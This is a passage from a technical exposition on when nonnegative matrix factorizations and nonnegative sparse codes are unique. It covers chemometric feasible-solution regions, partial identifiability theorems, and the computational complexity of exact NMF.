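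If every coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the polytope is a cube and the ellipsoid is the unit ball. Let RH be an alternative set of codes in the cube. Every row of R then has an inner product between −1 and 1 with each true code, and therefore with every point of the ball. Each row must then have length at most one, so |det R| ≤ 1 by Hadamard's inequality. If equality holds, the rows are perpendicular and have length one. By the contact condition, each row is then a standard basis vector or its negative, so the factorization is unique up to order and sign.

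For example, the eight codes (±1, ±0.5) and (±0.5, ±1) form an octagon that contains the unit circle and touches it only at the midpoints of the square's sides. They therefore satisfy the condition, although half of their entries are negative and none is zero. Rotating them by 45 degrees would keep det(HHᵀ) the same but move (1, 0.5) to about (0.35, 1.06), outside the square.

Thus neither nonnegativity nor sparsity is essential for identifiability. Nonnegativity is one way to confine the codes to a region whose shape determines the axes. A regular hexagon centered at the origin, for example, doesn't determine them, because it looks the same after a rotation by 60 degrees, and so rotated codes would fit as well as the true ones. Tatli and Erdogan therefore admit only polytopes with suitable symmetries. These include the cube, the region where the absolute values of the coefficients sum to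 at most one, and the nonnegative parts of both. One can also require only some coefficients to be nonnegative. Vu Thanh extends the approach to models in which both factors lie in known polytopes.

The orthant has a practical advantage over the cube. Using the cube requires knowing the range of each coefficient or choosing its scale, and the codes have to reach both ends of the range. Nonnegativity fixes the signs of the components and requires no upper limit, although the volume criterion still needs a normalization.

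Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, handle signed, sparse codes without needing known ranges. They minimize |det W| for a square dictionary while limiting the sum of absolute values in each row of H to one, which can always be achieved by rescaling the atoms. Suppose the codes are random, with each entry nonzero with probability s and normally distributed when nonzero. Then the probability that the true factors are not identifiable is at most 4 exp(r log r − ns(1 − s)), where r is the number of atoms and n is the number of data points. With 10 atoms, s = 0.2 and 200 data points, this bound is about 0.05%.

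That result, like the others in this section, requires linearly independent atoms. *Global Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionary Learning via L1 and Volume Minimization* (Sun and Huang, 2025) removes this restriction by minimizing a weighted sum of the codes' absolute values plus the logarithm of the dictionary's volume. Sun and Huang prove that this criterion identifies an overcomplete dictionary if the signed codes satisfy a stronger scattering condition in the cube. They also show that, for random sparse codes and r atoms in m dimensions, a constant times (r²/m) log(r²/m) data points are enough with very high probability. For 400 atoms in 100 dimensions, that is about 12,000 times the constant.

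## What can be known when the factorization is not unique?

Even when many NMFs fit the data, they may all have similar atoms, or share some atoms exactly. Chemists have studied the range of possible solutions since the 1970s, because their measurements often have no unique factorization. They record the spectrum of a mixture repeatedly during a reaction. Each measured spectrum is approximately the sum of the pure substances' spectra, weighted by their concentrations. If the measured spectra are the columns of X, the pure spectra are the columns of W, and each row of H is a concentration profile, the concentration of one substance over the course of the reaction.

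Chemists call the freedom that remains beyond order and scale "rotational ambiguity," although the transformations involved need not be rotations. As Sawall, Schröder and colleagues explain in *On the ambiguity underlying multivariate curve resolution methods*, any invertible matrix Q that keeps both WQ and Q⁻¹H nonnegative gives another factorization of the same matrix.

### Two substances

In 1971, Lawton and Sylvestre worked out the full range of solutions for two substances. Suppose substance A turns into substance B, and their spectra at three wavelengths, each scaled to sum to one, are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). A chemist measures the mixture when 20%, 50% and 80% of A has reacted, and gets (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5).

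Both pure spectra must lie on the line through these three points, so they have the form (0.6 − 0.5u, 0.3, 0.1 + 0.5u). The true A is at u = 0, the true B is at u = 1, and the measurements are at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Nonnegativity allows any u from −0.2 to 1.2. Since the measurements must lie between the two pure spectra, any A with u from −0.2 to 0.2, paired with any B with u from 0.8 to 1.2, fits the data exactly.

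| Position of A and B | Spectrum of A | Spectrum of B | Share of A in the three mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (true) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 80%, 50%, 20% |
| −0.2 and 1.2 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 71%, 50%, 29% |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 100%, 50%, 0% |
| −0.2 and 0.8 | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 60%, 30%, 0% |

The spectra vary only moderately, but A's share of the first mixture can range from 60% to 100%. At the outer end of each interval, the spectrum reaches zero at some wavelength, and at the inner end it equals a measured spectrum. Sawall, Jürß and colleagues give formulas for both ends, for any two-component data, in *On the analysis and computation of the area of feasible solutions*. The interval for A shrinks to a single point only if the chemist measures pure A and finds a wavelength at which only B absorbs light.

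### Three substances and two polygons

With three substances, the scaled spectra lie in a plane instead of on a line. Borgen and Kowalski showed in 1985 how to find the possible spectra by drawing two polygons in this plane. The inner polygon is the convex hull of the measured spectra, and the outer polygon consists of all points in the plane with no negative entries. As before, an exact NMF with three atoms is a triangle that fits between the two.

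The area of feasible solutions (AFS) is the set of points that are corners of at least one such triangle. More generally, it is the set of all scaled atoms that occur in some exact NMF of X with r atoms, where r is the rank of X. The concentration profiles have their own AFS.

To test whether a point belongs to the AFS, one can draw the two tangents from it to the inner polygon and extend them to the edge of the outer polygon. The point belongs if the triangle it forms with the two endpoints contains the inner polygon.

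In a small example from Sawall, Schröder and colleagues, the data constrain the three components to very different degrees. The data points are (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Nonnegative atoms cannot cancel, so only the atom (1, 0, 0) can produce the first data point. The second data point has a zero in its last coordinate, so only atoms with a zero there can contribute to it. The remaining inequalities leave the following possibilities, up to scale, where a, b and c are between 0 and 1 and b + a(1 − c) ≤ 1.

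| Component | Atom | Shape of its AFS | Coefficients in the three data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | a point | 1, 1 − a, 1 − b − a(1 − c) |
| 2 | (a, 1, 0) | a line segment | 0, 1, 1 − c |
| 3 | (b, c, 1) | a square | 0, 0, 1 |

The first component has a unique atom but the least certain coefficients, while the reverse is true of the third. The choices also depend on one another. If the second atom is (1, 1, 0), then a = 1, so b can be at most c, which rules out half of the square for the third atom. The AFS doesn't show this dependence because it describes the possibilities for each atom separately.

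### Computing the region

Running an NMF program from several starting points, much as researchers retrain sparse autoencoders to see whether the same features return, can reveal that a factorization is not unique. But Gillis and Rajkó point out that this generally does not produce the whole set of solutions. FACPACK, a free software package from the University of Rostock, maps the set for three components by a method called polygon inflation:

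1. Find one NMF. Its three atoms are three points in the AFS.
2. Around each point, draw a triangle whose corners lie on the boundary of the AFS.
3. Choose an edge, and move from its midpoint at a right angle until you reach the boundary. Add that boundary point as a new corner.
4. Repeat this where the last refinement changed the polygon most, and stop when the changes become negligible.

To decide whether a point belongs to the AFS, the program checks that the point lies in the outer polygon, then searches for two more atoms that complete the factorization. In a test by Sawall, Schröder and colleagues on simulated data, polygon inflation located the boundary to within about 0.002 in 2.9 seconds. Testing every point of a fine grid was slightly more accurate but took 6,143 seconds. For noise-free data, the geometric construction of Borgen and Kowalski was faster and more accurate than either.

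The AFS can have more than three pieces. One of their examples uses the six arrangements of 1, α and 0 from the earlier sections, with α = 0.5 and the zeros replaced by 0.075. Its AFS has six pieces, three around the true atoms and three around the atoms of the upside-down triangle. Ordinary polygon inflation starts from a single NMF and would need changes to find all six pieces, but other methods in FACPACK can handle this case.

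For each component, another program, MCR-BANDS, searches for the factorizations in which that component contributes the most and the least to the data, instead of mapping the region. It measures the contribution as the sum of squares of wᵢhᵢ divided by that of X, where wᵢ is the atom and hᵢ is its row of H. This gives two extreme spectra and two extreme concentration profiles per component, for any number of components.

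These extremes only approximate the true range, because a spectrum can have the largest total contribution without being the highest at every wavelength. In a simulated reaction with three substances, they enclosed most of the possible spectra and profiles that FACPACK found, but the upper limit for one spectrum was poor over about a fifth of the wavelengths. Sawall, Jürß and colleagues had reported that for two or three components, the extremes lie on the boundary of the AFS, but in this later test one extreme was slightly inside the boundary.

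### What a known spectrum reveals

Chemists often know the spectrum of at least one substance. In the two-substance example, knowing A's spectrum determines B's concentration profile up to scale. If A is at u = 0, the amount of B in each mixture is proportional to u, so the amounts are in the ratio 0.2 : 0.5 : 0.8 whatever B's spectrum is. A's profile stays uncertain because it depends on B's position.

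This link between the two factors is called complementarity, or duality. A component's coefficient is a linear function of the data point that is zero at every other component's atom. If we know all the atoms but one, only one linear function, up to scale, is zero at all of them, so we know the remaining component's coefficients up to scale but not its atom. With three substances and one known spectrum, the concentration profiles of the other two must each lie on a straight line in their AFS.

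Sawall, Schmode and colleagues (2018), in *A chemometric study in the area of feasible solution*, applied this to a real experiment. They added increasing amounts of a strong acid to a dye and recorded 12 spectra at 401 wavelengths. The dye occurs in three forms: neutral, protonated, and an intermediate dimer of two dye molecules. The two factors have 3 × (12 + 401) = 1,239 entries in all, but each spectrum or profile is a point in a two-dimensional AFS. Sawall and colleagues plotted the possible curves and judged the ambiguity from the width of the resulting bands:

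| Form of the dye | Spectrum | Concentration profile |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | almost unique | very little ambiguity |
| Dimer | considerable ambiguity | almost unique |
| Protonated | almost unique | considerable ambiguity |

The dimer shows complementarity at work. The other two spectra are almost certain, so its profile is too, although its own spectrum is not.

Requiring the total amount of dye to stay constant did not remove the ambiguity. Sawall and colleagues therefore assumed that the first spectrum, recorded before they added any acid, came from the neutral dye alone, and that the last came from the protonated dye alone. These two spectra determined the dimer's profile up to scale. Separate fluorescence measurements gave the profiles of the neutral and protonated forms, and those two profiles determined the dimer's spectrum.

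As a check, they fitted a model of the reaction to the resulting profiles. The fitted curves differed from the profiles by 9% to 10%, compared with 20% to 24% for a standard alternative method. The closer fit supports the solution, but nonnegativity alone did not produce it.

Knowing something about a profile's shape can also help. An intermediate product often builds up and then disappears, so chemists may require its profile to have only one peak (to be unimodal). This requirement does not rule out any profiles in the two-substance example, where all the possible profiles of a substance are shifted and stretched copies of one another. With three substances, a wrong profile can blend curves of different shapes and have two peaks, so the requirement can exclude it. In a simulated reaction studied by Sawall, Jürß and colleagues, requiring unimodal concentration profiles reduced the AFS of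 both the profiles and the spectra.

### When noise leaves no solution

With noisy data, there may be no exact solution. In *Handling experimental data in FACPACK* (2026), Sawall, Kubis and colleagues studied two sets of infrared spectra, and the AFS was empty for both under strict nonnegativity. Subtracting the background had produced small negative values, and some data points lay outside the outer polygon. A program must then relax one of the requirements. FACPACK keeps the best fit of rank r and allows small negative entries in the factors, while MCR-BANDS keeps the factors nonnegative and allows a worse fit, so the two programs solve slightly different problems.

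FACPACK users must choose how large a negative entry to tolerate, as a fraction of the largest entry in the same spectrum or profile. The region can exclude the true solution if the tolerance is too small, and becomes too wide to be useful if it is too large. In an earlier infrared data set, Sawall, Jürß and colleagues found that the region had three separate pieces at a tolerance of 0.75%, which had merged into a ring at 0.8%.

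The 2026 study proposes estimating the noise by comparing the data with a smoothed version, then setting the tolerance from this estimate and the most negative value in the data. On simulated data with known noise, this gave tolerances of about 2.5% and a region close to the noise-free one. The method worked less well on the real data. For the first data set, the region contained only two of the three reference spectra until the researchers quadrupled one tolerance. For the second, the region was empty until they quadrupled both, to about 7% for the spectra and 10% for the concentrations.

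The second data set also had a distorted baseline. The chemically plausible spectra had broad negative stretches that canceled out in the product WH and so were not visible in the data. Raising the tolerance further would have made the region too wide. The researchers instead corrected the baseline of the estimated spectra and subtracted the difference from the data. This worked, but it relied on their judgment of which spectra were plausible.

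Noise also weakens the constraints from known spectra. A small error in a reference spectrum shifts the corresponding line in the other AFS, and the shift is larger when the spectrum is close to the origin of FACPACK's coordinates. That origin represents the dominant pattern in the data, so a distinctive spectrum gives a more reliable constraint than one that resembles this pattern.

### When some components are unique

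Mapping the AFS is practical mainly for up to four components. But one can sometimes prove that a component is unique from a single factorization, without mapping anything. Gillis and Rajkó call an atom identifiable if every exact NMF with the same number of atoms contains it, up to scale. This is partial identifiability, since the other atoms may still vary. They turned an informal rule from chemistry into a theorem for the case where r is the rank of X. An atom is identifiable if

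- it appears alone in at least one data point, and
- the rows of W in which it is zero have rank r − 1.

In any other NMF, the data point that contains only this atom is a sum of the new atoms with nonnegative weights. No terms can cancel, so every new atom with a positive weight must be zero wherever the original atom is zero. By the second condition, the only vectors in the data's subspace with those zeros are multiples of the original atom, so one of the new atoms must be a multiple of it.

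In the two-polygon picture, the atom is a corner of both polygons. Any triangle between them must contain that point, and can do so only by having a corner there.

Gillis and Rajkó illustrate the theorem with the following matrix, whose three columns serve as both the data points and the atoms:

| Row | Atom 1 | Atom 2 | Atom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
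| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Atom 1 is identifiable because it is zero in rows 4 and 5, which are linearly independent. The other two atoms are not identifiable because each is positive in every row, and an identifiable atom's support cannot contain another atom's support. Full uniqueness requires every atom to meet this same support condition.

Without row 5, atom 1 is no longer identifiable, because the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 2) also generate all three data points, and none of them is a multiple of (2, 1, 1, 0). Row 5 rules out this alternative. The first data point is the sum of the first two vectors, so both would need a zero in row 5. The other two data points each contain the third vector once, so its row 5 entry would have to be both 1 and 2.

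Even without row 5, every NMF close to the original still contains atom 1, so this is another case in which the alternative factorization is far from the original. Gillis and Rajkó also show how to apply their theorems in sequence, which can prove that more atoms or rows of H are unique after the first.

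## How hard is it to find an exact nonnegative factorization?

The uniqueness theorems compare a known factorization with other possible ones. Finding a factorization is a separate problem, and the first step is determining the number of atoms.

### Rank and nonnegative rank

The nonnegative rank of a matrix X is the smallest number of atoms in any exact NMF of X. It is at least the ordinary rank, because an NMF is also an ordinary factorization. It is at most the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, because X = IX = XI. Cohen and Rothblum proved in 1993 that the two ranks are equal whenever the ordinary rank is at most 2.

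They can differ at rank 3, as in the 4 × 4 matrix from the earlier sections, an example known since Thomas (1974):

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **1** |

The rank is 3, but the four bold entries show that three atoms are not enough. An NMF is a sum of nonnegative pieces, each an atom multiplied by its row of H. Suppose one piece is positive at the bold entries of both row 1 and row 2. Then its atom is positive in row 1 and its row of H is positive in column 3, so the piece is positive in row 1, column 3. But the matrix has a zero there, and the other pieces can't cancel a positive value because they have no negative entries. Every other pair of bold entries leads to a similar contradiction, so each piece is positive at no more than one bold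 entry, and an NMF needs at least four pieces. The two factorizations we already have use exactly four.

*Computing Lower Bounds on the Nonnegative Rank via Non-Convex Optimization Solvers* (Baeckelant, Vandaele and Gillis, 2026) calls such a collection of entries a fooling set. A fooling set does not always give the best possible bound. In the 5 × 5 matrix with entries (i − j)², the largest fooling set has three entries, but at least four pieces are needed to cover all the positive entries without covering a zero.

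The two ranks can be far apart in larger matrices of this form. The rank is 3 for every size n ≥ 3, since (i − j)² = i² − 2ij + j². To bound the number of atoms, suppose Sᵢ denotes the set of atoms that are positive in row i. The entry in row j and column j is zero, so data point j uses no atom in Sⱼ. If Sⱼ contained Sᵢ, data point j would also be zero in row i, which happens only when i = j. So none of the n sets contains another, and r atoms allow at most "r choose ⌊r/2⌋" such sets. For n = 1,000, an exact factorization therefore needs at least 13 atoms.

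A small part of a matrix is also enough to prove a lower bound on its ordinary rank, because a matrix has rank at least r exactly when some r × r submatrix has rank r. For nonnegative rank, a small part may not be enough. Moitra (2012), in *A Singly-Exponential Time Algorithm for Computing Nonnegative Rank*, constructs matrices with 3rn rows and 3rn columns whose nonnegative rank is at least 4r, although any selection of fewer than n rows has nonnegative rank at most 3r.

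### A polytope between two others

The picture of a triangle between two polygons extends to any number of atoms. The inner polytope is the convex hull of the scaled data points, and the outer one is the part of the orthant where the entries sum to one. An exact NMF with k atoms exists if and only if a polytope with at most k corners fits between them. Dobbins, Holmsen and Miltzow credit this equivalence to Cohen and Rothblum in *A Universality Theorem for Nested Polytopes* (2019).

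If k equals the rank of X, we can replace the outer polytope with its slice in the subspace spanned by the data, and the polytope in the middle is a simplex. For the 4 × 4 matrix, the scaled columns are the corners of a square. The slice consists of the nonnegative vectors with x₁ + x₄ = x₂ + x₃ = ½, which is the same square. No triangle can both contain this square and lie inside it, which gives a second proof that three atoms are not enough.

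With four atoms, the middle polytope can be the square, which gives the factorization whose atoms are the data points. It can also be a tetrahedron whose corners are the single pixels. The tetrahedron extends outside the plane of the data, which is possible only because the number of atoms exceeds the rank. *On the Geometric Interpretation of the Nonnegative Rank* (2010) describes the general case, in which the middle polytope can have more dimensions than the inner one.

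### A logic puzzle made of triangles

Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, used this geometry to prove that exact NMF is NP-hard. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into NMF. In 3-SAT, the task is to make each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true," is satisfied.

Vavasis represents a variable with a small geometric problem that has exactly two solutions. The problem is to find a triangle inside the unit square that contains the points (0, ½), (1, ½), (½, ¼) and (½, ¾). The first two points lie on opposite sides of the square. A triangle can't have two parallel edges, so it must have a corner at one of these two points. To cover the other points, it must also have the entire opposite side of the square as an edge. The only solutions are a triangle that points left and one that points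 right.

We can turn this into a data matrix by listing x, 1 − x, y and 1 − y for each point and multiplying by 4. The data points become (0, 4, 2, 2), (4, 0, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3, 1), and the matrix has exactly two NMFs with three atoms:

| Triangle | First atom | Second atom | Third atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points right ("false") | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 1) |
| Points left ("true") | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 1, 1) |

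The full construction uses one copy of this gadget for each variable and one extra coordinate for each clause. If a variable's setting fails to satisfy its part of a clause, one of its atoms must be positive in that clause's coordinate. One more data point must contain a fixed amount of every such atom, but its value in each clause's coordinate is only large enough for two and a half failures. At most two of a clause's three parts can therefore fail, so every clause is satisfied. A simplex fits between the polytopes exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

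In these instances, the number of atoms equals the rank of the data. So even deciding whether the nonnegative rank equals the rank is NP-hard, although the rank is easy to compute.

### When the number of atoms is small

The number of atoms needed grows with the size of the puzzle, but many applications need only a few. Arora and colleagues showed in 2011 that, for any fixed number of atoms r, a polynomial-time algorithm can find an exact NMF or establish that none exists.

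An exact NMF is a solution of the polynomial equations WH = X and the inequalities W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0. General algorithms can decide whether such a system has a solution, but their running time is exponential in the number of unknowns. The obvious system, which Cohen and Rothblum used, has an unknown for every entry of W and H. Rewriting the system with fewer unknowns reduces the running time.

Suppose first that r equals the rank of X. Let B be a matrix whose columns are a basis for the span of the data points, and C a matrix whose rows are a basis for the row space of X. Then W = BS and H = TC for some r × r matrices S and T, so 2r² unknowns are enough to describe the factorization, however large X is.

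If r is larger than the rank, the atoms can be linearly dependent, and a single matrix T may not produce all the codes. Each data point needs only a linearly independent subset of the atoms, and each subset has its own matrix. Arora and colleagues used separate unknowns for up to 2ʳ such matrices. Moitra noticed that these matrices are all inverses of parts of the same dictionary. By Cramer's rule, their entries are ratios of polynomials in a common set of unknowns, which brings the number of unknowns back to 2r².

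| Method | Unknowns | For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and five atoms | Running time for an m × n matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry of W and H | (m + n)r | 10,000 | exponential in m and n |
| Arora and colleagues | 2r²2ʳ | 1,600 | (mn) to a power of order r²2ʳ |
| Moitra | 2r² | 50 | (mn) to a power of order r² |

The exponent can't grow more slowly than r if the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture, is true. Arora and colleagues proved that an algorithm with a slower-growing exponent could be used to solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^o(n) steps, which the hypothesis rules out. Their proof replaces Vavasis's square with a hexagon that allows N different triangles, so each gadget represents a choice among N numbers instead of a choice between true and false. A gap remains between this lower bound of order r and Moitra's r².

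These running times are polynomial but very large even for small matrices. *Conic-Optimization Based Algorithms for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) estimates about 7 × 10¹⁰ steps for a 4 × 4 matrix with three atoms and 2 × 10²² for a 5 × 5 matrix with four, ignoring constants in the exponent. Baeckelant and colleagues know of no practical implementation.

Noisy data are harder still. Exact NMF with two atoms is easy because the polytopes are segments, and the ends of the outer segment can serve as the atoms. But Vandaele (2026) proves in *Strong NP-Hardness of Rank-2 Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that finding the two-atom NMF with the smallest squared error is NP-hard. In the proof, one atom has to account for a very large row and column. The remainder is positive where two points of a network are connected and negative where they are not, so the best second atom gives the size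 of the largest fully connected group, which is NP-hard to compute. An AI-generated proof that the problem is NP-hard had already appeared in September 2026, after Vandaele had started working on it.

### Factors that are not fractions

Cohen and Rothblum asked in 1993 whether a matrix of rational numbers always has an NMF with rational factors and the fewest possible atoms. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Requires Irrationality* (Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues, 2016) gives a counterexample, a 6 × 11 matrix with rank 4 and nonnegative rank 5. Every NMF of this matrix with five atoms contains irrational numbers, so an NMF with rational factors needs six.

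They started from two nested polytopes in three dimensions, both with rational corners. Only one polytope with five corners fits between them, and the coordinates of its corners involve √2. This gave six data points, but a different set of five atoms might exist outside the data's subspace. To rule that out, they added five more data points that are rational approximations of the true atoms.

Shitov (2016), in *A Universality Theorem for Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, gives a smaller example of how rational data can force an irrational number. Take the table with rows (1, 1, a), (b, y, 1) and (c, 2, y), where the letters are unknown nonnegative numbers. If the table has rank one, its third column is a times its second, so 1 = ay and y = 2a, which give y² = 2 and therefore y = √2. Shitov also shows how to replace the unknown entries with extra rows and columns of known numbers, and used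 this to independently find a rational matrix that needs irrational factors.

Irrational factors don't prevent numerical work, because Moitra's algorithm can approximate them to any accuracy. They matter for the theory because one can't always prove that an NMF exists by writing its entries as fractions.

### As hard as polynomial equations over the reals

Shitov's method can encode any polynomial equation, which shows that exact NMF is equivalent to the existential theory of the reals when r is part of the input. The existential theory of the reals is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The complexity class ∃ℝ consists of all problems that can be translated into it in polynomial time.

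Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, compare ∃ℝ with NP. The unknowns in NP are true-or-false values, so one can write down a proposed solution and check it quickly, whereas the unknowns in ∃ℝ are real numbers, which may have no short exact description. ∃ℝ contains NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers doubt that ∃ℝ equals NP, but nobody has proved that they differ. If they do, exact NMF is not in NP and therefore not NP-complete. Vavasis proved only that it is NP-hard, though his result is often misreported as a proof of NP-completeness.

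The theorem also shows that, for any polynomial equation with rational coefficients, some rational matrix has a set of exact NMFs that matches the equation's solutions between 0 and 1, up to a change of coordinates. Such a set can consist of one point, several separate points or a curved surface. Dobbins and colleagues give an example of nested polytopes whose solutions form a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

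### Unique but hard to find

A factorization can be easy to find without being unique, as in the two-substance example from chemistry. It can also be unique but hard to find, which follows from Shitov's theorem and the difficulty of factoring large integers. Suppose a large number is the product of two different unknown primes. We can write long multiplication in binary as a system of polynomial equations whose unknowns are the digits and carries. If we also require the smaller prime to come first, the system has exactly one solution. Shitov's construction then produces, in polynomial time, a matrix with exactly one NMF for a certain number of atoms, and the digits of the primes can be read from its factors. An algorithm that could efficiently find every unique NMF would therefore break RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of finding such primes.

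Separability also leads to an efficient algorithm, unlike the sufficiently scattered condition, which is NP-hard even to check.

### Why most uniqueness theorems assume equal ranks

Most of the uniqueness theorems in the earlier sections assume that the number of atoms equals the rank of the data, which implies that the rank and nonnegative rank are equal. They assume this mainly because an invertible matrix Q then relates any two exact factorizations. Chistikov and colleagues could not rely on such a Q, so they had to sort the possible dictionaries for their matrix into four types, according to the zeros in the first two rows, and treat each type separately.

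Arora and colleagues give another reason, which concerns the codes. If the scaled atoms are linearly dependent, there are always two groups with no atom in common whose convex hulls intersect. A data point in the intersection can be written as a mixture of either group. For example, if the four images of the 4 × 4 matrix are the atoms, the image (1, 1, 1, 1) is the sum of the first and fourth, and also of the second and third. In a topic model, the same document could be about two different sets of topics, with none in common. Arora and colleagues therefore consider it unnatural to allow dependent atoms. They add that if the atoms are independent, any reasonable random process would almost surely produce data whose rank equals the number of atoms.

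The second claim depends on what counts as reasonable. Swimmer without its torso is an exception, with 16 linearly independent atoms but data of rank 13. Its factorization and that of Chistikov and colleagues' matrix are still unique, so uniqueness does not require equal ranks. But theorems that assume equal ranks cannot apply to an overcomplete dictionary, because the rank of the data cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

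## When the dictionary is known, does nonnegativity determine the sparse code?

An overcomplete dictionary W, with r atoms in m dimensions (r > m), is easier to study when we already know it. Even then, as the first section noted, a data point x = Wh can have many codes, because adding any nonzero vector v with Wv = 0 to h gives another code. Requiring the codes to be nonnegative rules out many of these v, and if h is also sparse, it may rule out all of them.

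### Sparsest, smallest, or only

It is easy to confuse three claims about a nonnegative code h:

- h is the sparsest nonnegative code of x, the one with the fewest nonzero entries.
- h has the smallest ℓ1 norm, which for a nonnegative code is the sum of its entries.
- h is the only nonnegative code of x.

The third claim implies the other two, but a two-dimensional example shows that the first two don't imply the third, or each other. Let the first two atoms be (1, 0) and (0, 1).

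| Third atom | Data point | Nonnegative codes | Sparsest | Smallest ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and their mixtures | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0, 1), (0.4, 0.4, 0) and their mixtures | (0, 0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| either | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

Shortening the third atom changes which code has the smallest ℓ1 norm, but it doesn't change which data points have only one nonnegative code.

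The claims also differ in how hard it is to find the code. Finding the sparsest nonnegative code is NP-hard in general, and Zhao (2012), in *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least ℓ1-Norm Nonnegative Solutions*, points out that there may be more than one sparsest code. Finding the code with the smallest ℓ1 norm takes only a linear program. If there is just one nonnegative code, any method that finds a nonnegative solution will find it. Donoho and Tanner (2008), in *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications*, note that minimizing the number of nonzeros, the sum, the negative entropy or the sum of squares then gives the same answer. Minimizing the sum of squares normally spreads weight over many atoms, but here it returns the sparse code.

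### All atoms on one side

A data point can have a unique nonnegative code only if all the atoms lie strictly on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, meaning that some direction u has a positive inner product with every atom. Wang, Xu and Tang (2010) prove this in *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* by considering the convex hull of the atoms.

Suppose the convex hull of the atoms does not contain the origin, and let u be the point of the hull closest to the origin. The hull lies on or beyond the plane through u that is perpendicular to u, so uᵀw ≥ ‖u‖² > 0 for every atom w. So if no vector has a positive inner product with every atom, the hull contains the origin, which means that some weighted average of the atoms is zero. The weights form a nonzero, nonnegative vector v with Wv = 0. Adding any positive multiple of v to a nonnegative code gives another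 nonnegative code for the same data point, so every data point that has one nonnegative code has infinitely many. This holds however sparse the original code is, even if it is the zero code.

If a suitable u does exist, multiplying x = Wh by uᵀ gives

uᵀx = (uᵀw₁)h₁ + … + (uᵀwᵣ)hᵣ.

All the terms are nonnegative, so none can exceed uᵀx. This limits the size of the codes, but there may still be many codes.

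A nonnegative dictionary with no zero atoms always meets the condition, because we can take u to be the vector of ones. A dictionary with entries of both signs may violate it, and always does if it contains a pair of opposite atoms. Nothing prevents a sparse autoencoder from learning such a pair.

Random signed dictionaries also tend to violate the condition when they are very overcomplete. If the entries are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the chance that all r atoms in m dimensions lie on one side of some plane through the origin equals the chance of at most m − 1 heads in r − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 40 atoms in 10 dimensions, this chance is about 0.05%. Adding a coordinate that equals 1 in every atom guarantees the condition. In an application, this coordinate would measure the sum of the code's entries.

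### Neighborly polytopes

Given such a direction u, we can rescale the data point x and every atom so that their inner products with u equal one. The atoms then lie in an (m − 1)-dimensional hyperplane, and every nonnegative code sums to one, so x is a weighted average of the atoms with the code's entries as weights. Let P be the convex hull of the rescaled atoms. A nonnegative code for x is unique exactly when the atoms it uses are linearly independent and are the vertices of a face of P that contains no other atom.

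To see why, note that a face of P is the set of points where some linear function reaches its minimum. We can therefore find a vector g with gᵀw = 0 for every atom that h uses and gᵀw > 0 for every other atom. Any other nonnegative code h′ of x satisfies

0 = gᵀx = (gᵀw₁)h′₁ + … + (gᵀwᵣ)h′ᵣ,

so h′ gives no weight to the atoms outside the face. The atoms on the face are independent, so their weights are determined and h′ = h. If the atoms that h uses don't form a face, x lies in the interior of a larger face or of P itself. We can then move slightly away from one of the other corners without leaving that region, which means that x is also an average that gives this corner some weight.

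With m = 3, the slice is a plane and P is a polygon. If four atoms are the corners of a square, a code that uses two neighboring corners is unique, because the side between them is a face. A code that uses two opposite corners is not unique. For example, the center of the square is the average of either pair of opposite corners.

A polytope is k-neighborly if every set of k of its corners forms a face. All nonnegative codes with at most k nonzero entries are therefore unique exactly when every atom is a separate corner of P and P is k-neighborly. The square is 1-neighborly but not 2-neighborly.

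The equivalence can fail without the rescaling, although Wang and colleagues state it for the original atoms. For example, the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) are the corners of a triangle, which is 1-neighborly, yet the data point (1, 1) has many nonnegative codes. Rescaling along the direction (1, 1) puts the third atom halfway between the other two, so it is no longer a corner.

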